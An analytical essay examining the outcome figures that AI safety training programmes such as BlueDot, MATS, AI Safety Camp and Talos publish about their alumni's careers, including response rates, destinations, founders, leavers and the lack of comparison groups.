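Many people take an introductory course or join a student group before applying for a fellowship, and these programmes are much larger than fellowships. BlueDot Impact reports in *About us* that over 10,000 people have taken its courses, at least four times the number of fellows expected to graduate from all research programmes in 2026. But BlueDot seems to have published detailed results for only one cohort, its 2022 alignment course, which admitted 342 people, or about 3% of that total.

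BlueDot grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. It moved to London in 2023 and moved its headquarters to San Francisco in 2026. The 2022 course was run online from the UK, so it was a European programme, but it is doubtful whether the newest courses are.

### From 18 people to 123

The 2022 course received 450 applications and cost about £440 per student. BlueDot Impact asked applicants for a CV or LinkedIn profile, any experience in AI safety, and their career plans. It estimated from the answers that 18 of the 342 people it admitted (5%) were already working on AI safety.

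Two years later, BlueDot's staff looked for all 342 online and sent out a survey. BlueDot concluded that 123 people were working roughly full-time on AI safety. It reports this as 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%.

BlueDot calculated the 36% from all 342 people, counting anyone it couldn't find and who didn't reply as not working in the field. Missing information therefore lowers the percentage, which makes the figure cautious in this respect. But BlueDot doesn't say how many people it failed to trace or how many answered the survey, so readers can't work out how much higher the true share could be.

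The definition of success was less strict. Staff looked for "signs of AI safety-motivated work", which describes why someone does a job rather than what the job is. It could cover an engineer at a frontier lab, a student group organiser or an independent researcher on a grant. BlueDot doesn't break the 123 down by employer, type of job or city, so the best study of an introductory course doesn't show how many people went to London, California or Brussels.

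BlueDot also didn't know who had taken the course. It asked discussion leaders to report attendance on a form, but they mostly didn't fill it in. The 342 are people who were offered a place, and the 123 "alumni" may include some who dropped out after a session or two. Suppose that 250 people finished. If all 123 were among them, 49% of those who finished would be working in the field. If 30 of the 123 had dropped out, the share would be 37%, and the course could take little credit for the careers of those 30.

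### The 20 who had other plans

The number of people working on AI safety rose by 105 between the application forms and the follow-up. BlueDot found from the forms that 85 of these people had wanted to work in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting there. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no career plans.

BlueDot compared the 20 people's plans with what they had done since and read their survey answers. It concluded that most of them wouldn't be working in AI safety without the course, but by the end of the same article it makes that claim about all 20.

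"Most" could mean as few as 11, so if BlueDot's judgement is right, the course changed the careers of between 3% and 6% of the people admitted. At £440 each, the 342 places cost about £150,000, or £7,500 per changed career if there were 20 and £13,700 if there were 11. Holton and Yagudin estimated that AI Safety Camp cost $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. The course therefore looks about as cheap or somewhat cheaper, though BlueDot counted any full-time safety work, while Holton and Yagudin counted researchers.

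The application forms are better evidence of what people had planned than their memories alone, because applicants filled them in in January 2022, before they knew how their careers would turn out. But they wanted a place on the course, which gave them a reason to exaggerate their interest in AI safety. Some of the 85 may have had no serious plans, in which case 20 is too low.

It could also be too high. Someone who applies for an alignment course without a career plan is still much more likely than the average graduate to end up working on alignment. OpenAI also released ChatGPT in November 2022, after the course but well before the follow-up. AI risk was then in the news and the field had more jobs, which might have led some of the 20 to change direction. BlueDot could have roughly estimated how many by running the same search on the 108 applicants it didn't admit.

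The course may have helped the other 85 too. BlueDot thinks it got them into useful jobs sooner and made them better at those jobs, but doesn't estimate how much sooner. If they started six months earlier on average, that added about 42 years of work on AI safety. The 20 could have added at most about 40 years between them by January 2024, because only two years had passed. Their total would later become the larger one if they stayed in the field, but the effect on the 85 still seems important.

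### A quarter within six months

BlueDot Impact claims on its current homepage that 25% of its graduates get "impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. It doesn't define an impactful role there, or give the number of graduates, the dates of their courses or the method used to calculate the figure.

If the 25% applied to all 10,000 people, 2,500 of them would have got such a role. BlueDot writes at the top of the same page that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well, so its graduates would have to make up a large part of the field.

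More likely, the claim is narrower than it looks. BlueDot may count as graduates only those who finished, or may have calculated the percentage only from survey respondents. "Impactful" may be a broad category. BlueDot teaches biosecurity, so a job in pandemic preparedness would presumably qualify. It also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs to enter the field. If it counts graduates living on these grants as having landed a role, it is funding some of the roles it reports, as Talos may be with its placements.

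The 36% and 25% figures measure different things, so they don't show a decline. The older figure is the share of people offered a place who were working on AI safety two years later. The newer one covers only graduates, is measured within six months, and isn't limited to AI safety. A quarter within six months would be impressive for courses of 25 to 40 hours, some of which people complete in a single week. By comparison, 61% of the MATS scholars who answered a survey five months after their extension were working full-time on safety, and they had spent more than half a year on research. BlueDot's 25% is easier to believe if many of its graduates were already well into a career or had a job lined up before they started.

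Two earlier claims by BlueDot Impact don't settle the matter. In a 2025 job advert, it wrote that it had trained about 5,000 people and that around 1,000 of them (20%) worked in "high-impact jobs". After the total had passed 7,000, it told job seekers that hundreds of graduates worked at Anthropic, DeepMind and UK AISI, which is the nearest it comes to publishing destinations. Even 200 people would be a lot for three employers, though under 3% of those trained. Neither claim excludes people who already had these jobs when they enrolled. A new civil servant at UK AISI might well take a free AI safety course to get up to speed, and would then be counted among the graduates who work there. The 2022 study at least estimated how many people were in the field beforehand.

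In that study, BlueDot predicted that its newer courses would have more impact because the teaching had improved. It had started recording who attended and who did the reading, and breaking up groups with poor attendance so that nobody was stuck with absent classmates. I expect these changes to help people learn.

The applicants have also changed. People who found an alignment course before ChatGPT existed were probably unusually interested in the subject, so the 2022 results are a poor guide to what a much larger and more varied group will do.

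BlueDot could trace 300 randomly chosen graduates instead of 10,000. If it found them all, it could estimate the share working in the field to within about five percentage points. It looked up more than 300 people for the 2022 study, when it was a far smaller organisation.

### What people plan at the end of a course

AIS Collab Germany runs introductory courses in which students and professionals spend two to three hours a week on reading and group discussion. Its public report, still marked as in progress, shows that the number of people involved falls quickly at this stage.

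| Course | Applied | Accepted | Active | Finished | Answered the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023 | 118 | nearly all | 63 | 30 | about 18 |
| Summer 2024 | 83 | 82 | 60 | 38 | about 8 |
| 2025 | 372 | 312 | 236 | not yet reported | not yet reported |

"Active" means someone came to at least one session, except in 2025, when it means the organisers had assigned them to a group. In summer 2024, 46% of the people accepted finished the course, or 63% of those who came to at least one session. The course accepted almost everyone, so its results are better evidence of what happens to curious newcomers than those of a fellowship that rejects nine applicants in ten.

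AIS Collab Germany reports that around 25% of the summer participants planned to explore a career related to AI safety. About eight of the 60 active participants replied, so this represents two people, and the share among all 60 could be anywhere from 3% to 90%. The winter figure, also about 25%, is slightly more reliable because it represents four or five people out of 18. The organisers call the results indicative rather than definitive.

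The summary also uses stronger wording than the descriptions of the individual courses. Participants in the summer course planned to "explore" careers, and the plans counted for the winter course could be as modest as an internship or a thesis. According to the summary, about a quarter of participants plan to pursue a long-term career in AI safety. A student who wants to write her master's thesis on interpretability hasn't said she plans such a career, though she may go on to one.

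Even students with firm plans may not follow them. They still have to find a supervisor, win a place on a fellowship or get a job, and they may discover along the way that they prefer something else. MATS compared the plans of 16 scholars, who were much further along than these students, with what they did next and found only four clear matches.

BlueDot's study gives a rough idea of how often people at the entry stage follow through on plans to work in AI safety. Of the 324 people who weren't yet in the field, 20 entered it without having planned to. That means at most 304 had said they wanted to work in AI safety, and 85 of those who had were doing so two years later, a rate of at least 28%. BlueDot knows how many people expressed an interest, so it could give the exact rate.

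If a quarter of the 60 German participants really planned careers in AI safety, and a third of those followed through, five would have entered the field, some of whom would have done so without the course. That might still be worthwhile. The organisers estimated the effort at nine or ten hours per person who finished, so the whole summer course took roughly 350 to 400 hours. They recommended a follow-up survey after three months, which would help, though most students would still be studying by then.

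### Where newcomers live

AIS Collab Germany published a list of where its 2025 participants lived when they joined, which few programmes do. By then the course had spread well beyond Germany. Of 234 participants, 32 lived in London, 15 in Paris, 12 in Berlin, 10 in Moscow, 9 in Bengaluru, 8 in New York, 5 each in Budapest and Amsterdam, and 4 in Oslo. The list names cities for only about half of the participants, so it doesn't show how many lived in Europe.

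These people had only just started, so the list doesn't show outcomes, but it provides the baseline for a study of migration. If the organisers looked up the 15 Parisians in 2028, they could count how many had moved to London or San Francisco. Fifteen people are too few to generalise from, but doing the same for all 234 would be informative.

### Cambridge and the European network

Cambridge AI Safety Hub, a student group, names employers but gives no numbers. Its *Membership Application* mentions past members at the UK AI Safety Institute, DeepMind, GovAI, Apollo Research, Redwood and MATS, among others. *AI Safety & Strategy Fast Track*, an advert for the group's introductory course, lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the institute. Both documents use the institute's old name, which it dropped in February 2025, so the lists are probably getting old.

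A Cambridge group should have impressive former members whatever it does, because it recruits at one of the world's best universities and some people join when they are already doing research. Several of the employers are in London, which is weak evidence that some members moved there, but many Cambridge graduates move to London anyway.

The hub also runs MARS, a part-remote mentorship programme. In the call for its 2025 round, the organisers wrote that previous participants had published at NeurIPS, ICML and EMNLP, three of the main conferences in machine learning and language technology, which could mean as few as one paper at each. Participants work about 8 to 15 hours a week alongside a degree or a job, so a paper shows that they did research during the programme, but not that they stayed in the field. For the 2026 round, Cambridge AI Safety Hub announced more than 20 projects and moved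 the opening week to Oxford, where it wanted to recruit mathematics students. The hub could follow up a group of that size in a few days.

Student groups find it harder than fellowships to track their alumni. A first-year undergraduate may not look for work for another three years, by which time her university email address has stopped working and the students who ran the group have left. Groups would need to ask for a personal email address at the start and pass the records from one committee to the next.

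Some of the most important results would be hard to capture even then. BlueDot Impact traces its origins to a handful of people in Cambridge who wanted to work on AI safety and couldn't find where to start. A table of alumni outcomes would list them as a few founders but wouldn't show the thousands of people they went on to teach.

The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) might be better placed to track past participants than any single group. In its launch announcement, it set out to connect Europe's isolated AI safety communities and support new ones, and it now recruits local organisers for AI Safety Collab, the international version of the German course. The recent entries in its list of forum posts are invitations to run or join courses and an advert for an executive director, and none reports on what past participants are doing. But local groups that already share a course could also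 share a sign-up form, with questions about where each person lives and whether they agree to be contacted again in two years.

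## The destinations compared

No programme has published a count of its alumni for all five destinations, and most haven't published one for any of them. The table gives the counts that exist. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin) is the source for the number who left after AI Safety Camp. Pivotal Research's call for applicants, *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, is the source for the organisations that Pivotal's alumni founded.

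| Programme | London or Bay Area | European academia | Policy | Founders | Left the field | Who counted, when, and out of how many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | | | | at least 16 people | 1 person | Founders: organisers, January 2025, no total. Leavers: outside evaluators, January 2024, 24 respondents |
| ML4Good | | | | | | Organisers, 2026, no total |
| ARENA | | | | | | Organisers, last day of five courses, 2024–2026, 143 people |
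| LASR Labs | | | | | | Organisers, undated, no total |
| MATS, alumni from before 2025 | | | | 10% | | Organisers, about 2025, no total |
| MATS, 2024 extension | | 4 people, country not given | | 1 person | | Organisers, December 2024, 18 respondents |
| Talos | | | 58 people | 3 organisations | | Organisers, November 2025, 83 alumni |
| ERA | | | | | | Organisers, undated, 27 named alumni out of more than 200 |
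| Pivotal | | | | 2 organisations | | Organisers, undated, no total |
| GovAI | | | about 60% | | | Organisers, a year after each fellowship, no total |
| BlueDot, 2022 course | | | | | | Organisers, January 2024, 342 people admitted |
| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | | | | | | Organisers, end of course, about 8 respondents |
| Cambridge AI Safety Hub | | | | | | Organisers, undated, no total |

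Only nine of the 65 destination cells are filled, and the column for London and the Bay Area is empty. A blank cell doesn't mean that nobody went there. LASR Labs, for example, names UK AISI as an employer of its alumni but doesn't give a number. Most programmes count whether alumni work in the field at all, presumably because funders ask about that, and this doesn't require recording anyone's city or type of employer.

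Some of the missing figures probably exist already. MATS recorded whether respondents to its 2025 alumni survey worked in government or academia, but the main results table leaves both out. ML4Good's 2026 impact assessment may have a breakdown too.

The nine entries also measure different things, so an average of any column would be meaningless. Talos's 58 people include some in AI safety roles outside policy, while GovAI's 60% leaves out anyone in a temporary post. MATS counts founders, whereas Talos and Pivotal name the organisations founded. The four PhD students from the MATS extension are the only entry under European academia, and some of them may be at American universities.

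### London and the Bay Area

The closest record of which cities alumni live in is the split of participants in the 2024 MATS extension between LISA, Berkeley and remote work. It shows where people were during the programme, but not where they settled. Some of those at LISA may have had to leave soon afterwards because visas for independent research have a six-month limit.

A rough alternative is to locate alumni's employers using two public lists. ERA names 27 alumni and their employers. AI Safety Camp's organisers keep a list of alumni positions, which Arb Research quoted in January 2024. The table below groups entries by the city of the employer's main office. GovAI moved in 2025, so it is under Oxford for the camp and London for ERA. The camp's column counts positions rather than people, includes internships and founders, and treats "2+ founders" as two.

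| Employer's main office | ERA (27 people) | AI Safety Camp (47 positions) |
|---|---|---|
| London | 9 | 16 |
| Oxford | 0 | 10 |
| Bay Area | 4 | 7 |
| Elsewhere in North America | 6 | 0 |
| Continental Europe | 0 | 3 |
| Remote, spread out, elsewhere or unclear | 8 | 11 |

London has about twice as many entries as the Bay Area in both columns. For the camp, the gap is wider when only longer-term posts are counted. Its seven Bay Area positions were three internships, a contract at Anthropic, two jobs at Redwood Research and one at OpenAI. In London, 14 of its 16 positions were jobs or founder roles, though six of those were at Apollo Research.

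This is weak evidence about where alumni live. Both lists are selective and leave out where people lived before. Some staff also work away from the main office, and offices move. After three years at LISA, BlueDot Impact announced in the invitation to its *BlueDot Leaving Party* that most of its staff were going to San Francisco. One of the 16 London positions belongs to a BlueDot founder, who may now live in California without having changed jobs.

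Job adverts are a second kind of indirect evidence, and they favour the Bay Area. In *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, a LessWrong discussion that is probably several years old, a commenter filtered the 80,000 Hours job board by city. Of 112 roles in AI safety and policy, 61 were in San Francisco, almost four times the 16 in London, and 35 were elsewhere or remote.

The gap is larger for AI jobs in general. *AI Hiring Geography*, by the anonymous GitHub user unitedideas (2026), counted 2,377 vacancies in the Bay Area and 276 in London, more than eight to one. The method is unclear, and few of these jobs would have involved safety. But if both counts are roughly right, London has a larger share of safety jobs (14%) than of AI jobs as a whole (6%).

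If alumni took jobs in proportion to these vacancies, the two lists would have several people in the Bay Area for each one in London, but the reverse is true. The most likely explanation is that people who train in or near London find it easier to stay, since many have no right to work in the US. Another possibility, which the lists can't rule out, is that British programmes keep better track of alumni who remain nearby.

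A job at an American lab no longer has to mean a move to California. TechRound's *Is London Becoming The World's Next AI Capital* reports that Anthropic has taken a London office with room for 800 people, up from 200. Most of them probably won't work on safety, but the office gives alumni a chance to join the company without a US visa. OpenAI has also hired for safety in London. JobGrid's *Data Scientist, Safety* (2026), posted in May, lists an on-site job there. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in the city. 80,000 Hours' job board has shown 28 open roles in safety, policy and security at DeepMind and the same number at OpenAI. The board tags DeepMind as UK and OpenAI as US West Coast, but the tags are a poor guide to where each job is, as OpenAI's London listing shows.

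Paris is the main place to look for alumni on the continent. According to 150sec, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all have offices there. None of the programmes reports how many of its alumni work in those offices.

This growth in London makes older alumni data a poor guide to where people go now. Someone who finished a programme in 2021 and wanted to work at Anthropic would normally have had to move to San Francisco, and UK AISI didn't exist yet. *A global capital for AI safety is emerging* (Nature, July 2026) describes the UK as gaining influence through its growing AI safety ecosystem. A survey of 2025 and 2026 alumni might find a larger share in London than in any of the lists.

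The way small organisations hire also helps keep people in the city where they trained. MATS interviewed hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that they relied most on having worked with a candidate, or on a recommendation from someone they trusted. These organisations can't spare senior staff to supervise a bad hire, so they want more evidence than a CV or even a publication provides.

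That is easier to get when employers and trainees share an office. LISA has housed Apollo Research, Leap Labs and BlueDot alongside five training programmes. In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Leap Labs writes that its first full-time research hire was an ARENA alum whom its founder had met in the office. This is only one hire, described in a testimonial that LISA chose, but two participants in a later ARENA course also entered hiring processes because they were at LISA.

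Programmes outside the hubs seem to have the reverse problem. In a comment on GreaterWrong, one of Pivotal's organisers wrote that Pivotal had run fellowships outside the established hubs and found them a poor way to build a new one. The fellowships were seasonal and did little to keep people in the city for long. The organiser gave no numbers, but someone who spends a summer at a fellowship in a city with no safety employers has to move or work remotely when it ends.

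Better data on jobs may be coming. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives headcounts for safety organisations, such as 31 people at METR and 19 at Apollo, which somebody could quickly match to cities. In spring 2026, MATS paid a contractor to find every AI safety organisation and estimate its staff and spending. The contractor writes in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026) that MATS expected to publish the results later in the year. Headcounts are imperfect because some people are listed at several organisations, including one man who held senior positions at four. They would still give a much better idea of how many safety jobs London has, but wouldn't show who fills them.

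### European academia

The four PhD students from the MATS extension made up 22% of the 18 people who answered. The share among all 36 fellows could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the non-respondents were doing a PhD, to 61%, if all of them were. MATS also reports that two fellows carried out a plan of "entering or continuing" a PhD, but a study of destinations needs to count those who entered a PhD separately from those who continued one.

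A doctoral student who takes a few months off for a fellowship and then returns to her PhD hasn't moved, though her topic may have changed. In the 2024 survey of MATS alumni, one respondent was back at Imperial College London, trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project. A 2024 ERA fellow says the programme helped advance the safety side of a PhD already under way. The Talos fellow Mason-Williams was a PhD student before, during and after his fellowship.

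Other alumni entered academia after their programme. One MATS respondent was in the first year of graduate school at Oxford, continuing research begun at MATS. Pivotal says its alumni have started PhDs at places including Oxford, EPFL and the Max Planck institutes. These are better examples of a programme sending people into European universities, although a student admitted to Oxford would often have been a strong candidate anyway. LASR Labs mentions alumni doing safety research in their PhD programmes but doesn't say when they enrolled.

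About 14 of the MATS respondents, or a fifth, already had a PhD. The postdoc working on unrelated topics has an academic employer but, judged by subject, belongs with those who left the field.

A count of PhD students can go out of date quickly, even though a PhD takes years. One MATS respondent was about to pause a PhD to join an alignment team at Anthropic. Surveys taken a few months before and after the move would have counted that person first in academia and then at a frontier lab.

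Universities advertise few of the jobs that people in the field look at. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Żurek, 2026) sorts three years of safety and security vacancies from the 80,000 Hours job board by type of employer. Universities and colleges accounted for 229 (6%), AI companies for 645 and non-profits for 440. Żurek identified universities by words in their names, so she probably missed some research institutes, and departments often advertise PhD places only on their own websites.

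Academia may therefore be a more common destination than the vacancies suggest. A PhD is also one of the few openings meant for people without much experience. MATS found that its fellows got into academia more easily than into frontier labs. Some fellows were reluctant to commit to a PhD for three or four years, which is understandable if they expect AI to change a lot before they graduate.

### Policy in Brussels, London and national capitals

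Neither Talos nor GovAI breaks down its policy figure by city, but the employers that programmes name suggest that alumni mostly end up in the capital their programme targeted. Talos names the European Commission and Brussels think tanks, while ERA's list leans towards London and includes several people at American policy organisations but nobody at an EU institution.

Selection explains part of this, since Talos prefers EU citizens, and people who want to work in Brussels are more likely to apply to it. ML4Good, which recruits mainly within each region, names both the Commission and UK AISI as alumni destinations.

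London has had far more public-sector job postings than Brussels, at least where people in AI safety would see them. Żurek found 386 postings from public institutions between March 2023 and March 2026, of which 215 (56%) were at UK AISI. Most of the others were in the US or elsewhere in the British government, with only a few in the EU institutions and member states.

However, many jobs at UK AISI aren't policy jobs in the usual sense. The job board tagged 84 of its 215 postings (39%) as needing policy skills, 117 as needing research skills and 71 as needing software engineering. (A posting can have more than one tag.) At the other public institutions, 128 of 171 postings (75%) were tagged as needing policy skills. A programme that counts everyone at UK AISI as working in policy will therefore overstate London's role as a policy destination and understate its role as a research one. Sorting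 alumni by job title would fix this, since those who test models for dangerous abilities could go under research and those who negotiate with other governments under policy.

The figures probably understate hiring in Brussels. Żurek notes that a single posting can cover several hires, and the EU institutions often recruit a whole group of staff through one call. They also advertise through their own channels. The 80,000 Hours board has a page for the EU AI Office, but a Belgian lawyer looking for a job at the Commission has no particular reason to check a careers site that started in Britain.

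National capitals are the hardest destination to assess. Talos mentions alumni in national parliaments without naming the countries or giving numbers, and no programme names anyone at a continental ministry. An adviser in the Bundestag, for example, needs fluent German and is unlikely to have found the job on an English-language job board, so alumni would be easiest to miss in national governments.

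People with technical training could also end up in policy. Several MATS respondents in 2024 were considering government or governance work. One thought the area badly needed people with technical knowledge but wasn't sure how to go about it. Hiring managers whom MATS interviewed in 2025 said that many technically strong candidates don't know how government works and can't learn much of it by reading. Their examples were mostly American, such as how Congress differs from the executive, but EU lawmaking is no easier to learn from a book.

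### Founders, and who gets credit for Apollo

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, is the best-known success of two programmes. AI Safety Camp's list, as Arb Research quotes it, includes two founders of Apollo and four employees. In its call for applicants to the summer 2026 programme, MATS lists Apollo first among the start-ups its alumni have co-founded and quotes Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, as saying that the organisation "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS".

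Hobbhahn took part in MATS in the winter of 2022–23. His mentor was Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. He is presumably also one of the two founders on the camp's list, since the organisers say both of Apollo's co-founders attended.

If Apollo needed both people who had met at the camp and the months at MATS, each programme could truthfully claim that Apollo wouldn't exist without it. A funder who added up the two claims would count Apollo twice. The camp hasn't made as strong a claim as Hobbhahn's. The closest is from Lucius Bushnaq, who works at Apollo and thinks the camp brought him into the field, which doesn't mean that the camp brought about Apollo itself.

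The camp's contribution to Apollo's staff still looks substantial. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts Apollo at 19 people. Six camp alumni would be nearly a third of that, though the two figures come from different years.

Like Apollo, Leap Labs is a London organisation linked to more than one programme. The camp lists one founder and one employee there, MATS lists it among its start-ups, and its first research hire came from ARENA, so all three programmes can cite it as a success. The camp also claims a founder of BlueDot as an alumnus.

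An organisation that comes directly out of a programme is much stronger evidence of the programme's influence than one whose founder once attended. AI Standards Lab is the clearest case. Arb Research describes it as a direct result of work done at AI Safety Camp, and the camp lists at least two of its founders. The camp clearly played a part, though the founders might have had the same idea elsewhere.

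Talos names CeSIA, in France, as an organisation that alumni founded, but it also grew out of the EffiSciences unit that started ML4Good. It therefore seems to owe at least as much to people who were already running training as to training they received. ML4Good lists SaferAI, also in France, as an employer, and Talos lists it as a placement host. Neither programme claims SaferAI's founders as alumni, and a list of employers doesn't show where founders trained.

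Several other organisations founded by alumni are on the continent. Talos names the KIRA Center in Germany. AI Safety Camp lists two founders of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague and one of the Existential Risk Observatory in the Netherlands. Of the 13 founders on the camp's list in January 2024, four started organisations in London and three on the continent. The other six founded Arb Research, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab, which are harder to place or outside Europe. None of the 13 founded an organisation clearly in the Bay Area, although seven of the camp's 47 positions were there. The sample is small, but founders are plausibly less likely to move than employees, since they can choose where to put the office and may not be able to get a US visa.

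MATS gives a percentage as well as names. In its call for the ninth programme, MATS wrote that 10% of alumni who finished before 2025 had co-founded an AI safety or security start-up that was still active. The cut-off date allows alumni time to start something, and "active" excludes organisations that have folded. In the call for summer 2026, MATS dropped both conditions and wrote that around 10% of alumni had co-founded start-ups. If that applies to all 446 fellows it mentions, about 45 people have co-founded start-ups, but the number of start-ups would be lower because founders often work in pairs.

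At this size, whether an organisation is still active matters a great deal. The contractor who mapped the field for MATS found many websites with a statement about why the problem matters, a contact address and no sign of further activity, and suspects in *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* that someone got excited one weekend and then stopped. A founder whose project lasted three months would probably stay on AI Safety Camp's list permanently.

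Founders differ in how much credit they give a programme. When MATS asked alumni in 2024, someone from Timaeus, which does interpretability research, thought the group's research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later. That is a much more modest claim than Hobbhahn's, though the 10% figure counts each organisation as one start-up. Pivotal gives two examples, PRISM Evals and Catalyze Impact, but doesn't say what the fellowship contributed to them.

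### People who left

The only count of leavers for any of these programmes comes from Arb Research's survey of AI Safety Camp, in which one of the 24 respondents had left. The share of leavers among all 249 participants could be anywhere from 0.4%, if none of the other 225 had left, to 91%, if all of them had.

The other programmes have similar gaps. About 85 MATS alumni didn't answer the 2024 survey, and half of the 2024 extension fellows weren't part of the follow-up. ERA publishes nothing about the jobs of at least 173 fellows. Many of these people may be doing well in the field, but they are probably more likely to have left it than those who replied.

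Some alumni can be traced, but it is unclear whether they have left AI safety. About 15 of the 72 MATS respondents in 2024 worked on neither alignment nor capabilities, which could mean a policy job, an unrelated PhD, unemployment or a career outside AI.

The three extension fellows without paid work may still have been pursuing careers in AI safety, as may one who was building skills in an industry job outside the field. The fellow in industry might have been following standard advice, since MATS reports that many of the group worried about employers who wanted three to five years of engineering experience. A few of the group had considered leaving the field for good. They mentioned working on other causes, earning money to donate, and doubts about whether alignment can be solved.

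A leaver may have lost interest or been unable to find a job, and a programme would want to respond differently to each. There is decent evidence that a lack of jobs is part of the reason people leave. The people MATS interviewed in 2025 described organisations that had money to hire but too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so they hired only people who needed little supervision. The interviewees also expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years as AI took over routine work. If they are right, later cohorts could have more leavers than those studied so far, even if teaching improves.

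Other people learn, or come to feel, that they don't belong. One MATS respondent rated the experience slightly negative overall because it had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community, but added that this might have been useful to realise. People can find this out sooner in a three-month fellowship than in a four-year PhD.

Alumni who aren't working on AI safety haven't necessarily left the field. At BlueDot, 219 of the 342 people on the 2022 course weren't known to be working on AI safety two years later, but most of them had never entered the field.

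The easiest way to learn more would be to ask former participants who left the field why they did. Arb Research suggested this in 2024, when it listed lack of interest and lack of funding as possible reasons. A programme could start with people whose profiles show a job in another field. Ten short phone calls might show whether people had stopped caring about AI risk or had run out of savings, though they would be too few to give a reliable percentage.

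### Work on AI capabilities

Alumni who help to make AI models more capable need their own category. They haven't left AI, and some may believe that they can make it safer from the inside. But a programme meant to reduce the risks of advanced AI could do harm by training them, whereas training someone who goes back to a bank doesn't carry that risk.

The published numbers are small. In the 2024 MATS survey, between one and three people described their work as capabilities research, and Clay roughly estimates that 30 fellows work at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Clay's figure is probably the better guide to how many alumni might be doing capabilities research, because it doesn't depend on how they describe their own work, though this also makes it too broad.

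Żurek counted 645 postings at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board, which had tagged 314 (49%) as information security and 90 as policy. 80,000 Hours picks jobs that it thinks could do good, so these postings aren't typical of what the labs advertise. But they show that some of Clay's 30 could be protecting models from theft or dealing with regulators.

The reverse mistake is also possible. Sorting alumni by employer alone would have put Rai Pokorny, the AI Safety Camp alum who joined OpenAI's Superalignment team to work on safety, in the same group as an engineer training the company's next model.

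Alumni don't always separate safety work from capabilities work, even in their own survey answers. According to MATS, some alumni on labs' safety teams ticked capabilities as well as alignment and control in the 2024 survey.

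## What alumni surveys cannot show

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety and with no ties to the programmes, checked what 17 AI safety training programmes had published about their results. Seven are European: AI Safety Camp, ARENA, BlueDot, ERA, LASR Labs, Talos and MARS (the Cambridge mentorship programme). She searched with AI tools and compared every figure with the live page. ML4Good wasn't among the 17. Adding it would change three of her five counts, if its programme director describes its later impact assessment correctly.

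| What the programme has published | Thomas-Walters's 17 | With ML4Good added |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 | 0 |
| The response rate of its outcome survey | 2 | 3 |
| A cost per outcome that includes overheads | 1 | 2 |
| Caveats beside the headline figure | 2 | 3 |
| Outcome measures fixed before a cohort ran | 0 | 0 |

The last row stays at zero because ML4Good chose its measures after the camps.

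The most serious gap is the lack of comparison groups. Programmes could fill the other gaps by keeping better records and publishing more of them. But even a programme that traced all its alumni and defined every term would not know how many would have ended up in the same positions without it.

Thomas-Walters estimates that funders have put at least $70 million into these programmes. She also noticed that the richest organisations tend to publish the least detail. AI Safety Camp, one of the poorest, is the only one that paid for an outside study and published it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS said the camp commissioned the study because its fundraising was going badly, while better-funded programmes had little reason to do so. He added that Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field, had investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results.

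There may be better evidence than what is public, but outsiders can't check it. Kidd agreed that an independent evaluation by a capable team would be preferable but doubted that enough people could do one, because judging whether research reduces AI risk takes a lot of expertise. This is a good reason to be modest about measuring the value of alumni's work, but it hardly justifies not counting how many rejected applicants got jobs.

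### Faults that a better survey could fix

A low response rate leaves a wide range of possible results, as the bounds formula shows. Skipped questions can also distort the result. MATS turned the answers to its 2025 alumni survey into yes-or-no outcomes and counted a blank as a no, so an alum who skipped the funding question is counted as having received none. This lowers the figures, while the surplus of successful alumni among respondents raises them. The published tables don't show which effect is bigger.

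Vague definitions can distort a placement rate as much as missing answers can. Suppose a programme has 20 alumni, of whom eight have jobs at safety organisations, three are doing PhDs on safety, three live on research grants, two are on another fellowship and four do something else. Its placement rate is 40% if it counts only jobs, 55% if it adds the PhD students, 70% if it also adds the grant holders and 80% if it adds the fellows too. Any of these figures is accurate if the programme explains what it counted. Thomas-Walters found several organisations giving different figures in different places, and she put this down to old numbers being left in place after somebody had updated the evidence. Writing down a definition before the cohort starts would prevent most of this.

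Timing is also a problem. Kidd said that the most important results of MATS, such as new organisations and leading roles on safety teams, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear. Thomas-Walters suggests checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision. Counting from that decision makes sense because rejected applicants have no programme end date. It also puts the programme at a slight disadvantage, since rejected applicants can look for work during the three months of the programme while the fellows are busy. A commenter who works in global health thought it might take three to five years to see whether a programme had sped careers up.

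### Asking people what they would have done

Every programme in the audit that mentions the counterfactual (what alumni would have done without the programme) relies on alumni's own answers. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2024, 78% thought it either possible or probable that they wouldn't have produced their publication without the programme.

It's a pity that MATS combined the two answers, because they can mean very different things. If everyone in the 78% meant a one-in-five chance that the paper wouldn't exist without MATS, the programme could claim credit for about 16% of the publications, but if they all meant nine in ten, it could claim about 70%. On speed, 10% of alumni thought that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said one to six months. On quality, 8% thought it had made the publication much better.

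Even a precise question would ask people to guess what they would have done without the programme. They may give a fellowship too much credit because they enjoyed it and like the staff, or too little because they prefer to think they would have succeeded anyway. BlueDot Impact partly avoided this problem by checking answers against people's earlier career plans, but it had no comparison group. Jamie Bernardi, who ran the courses, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so you will never know which of their later steps were due to the course.

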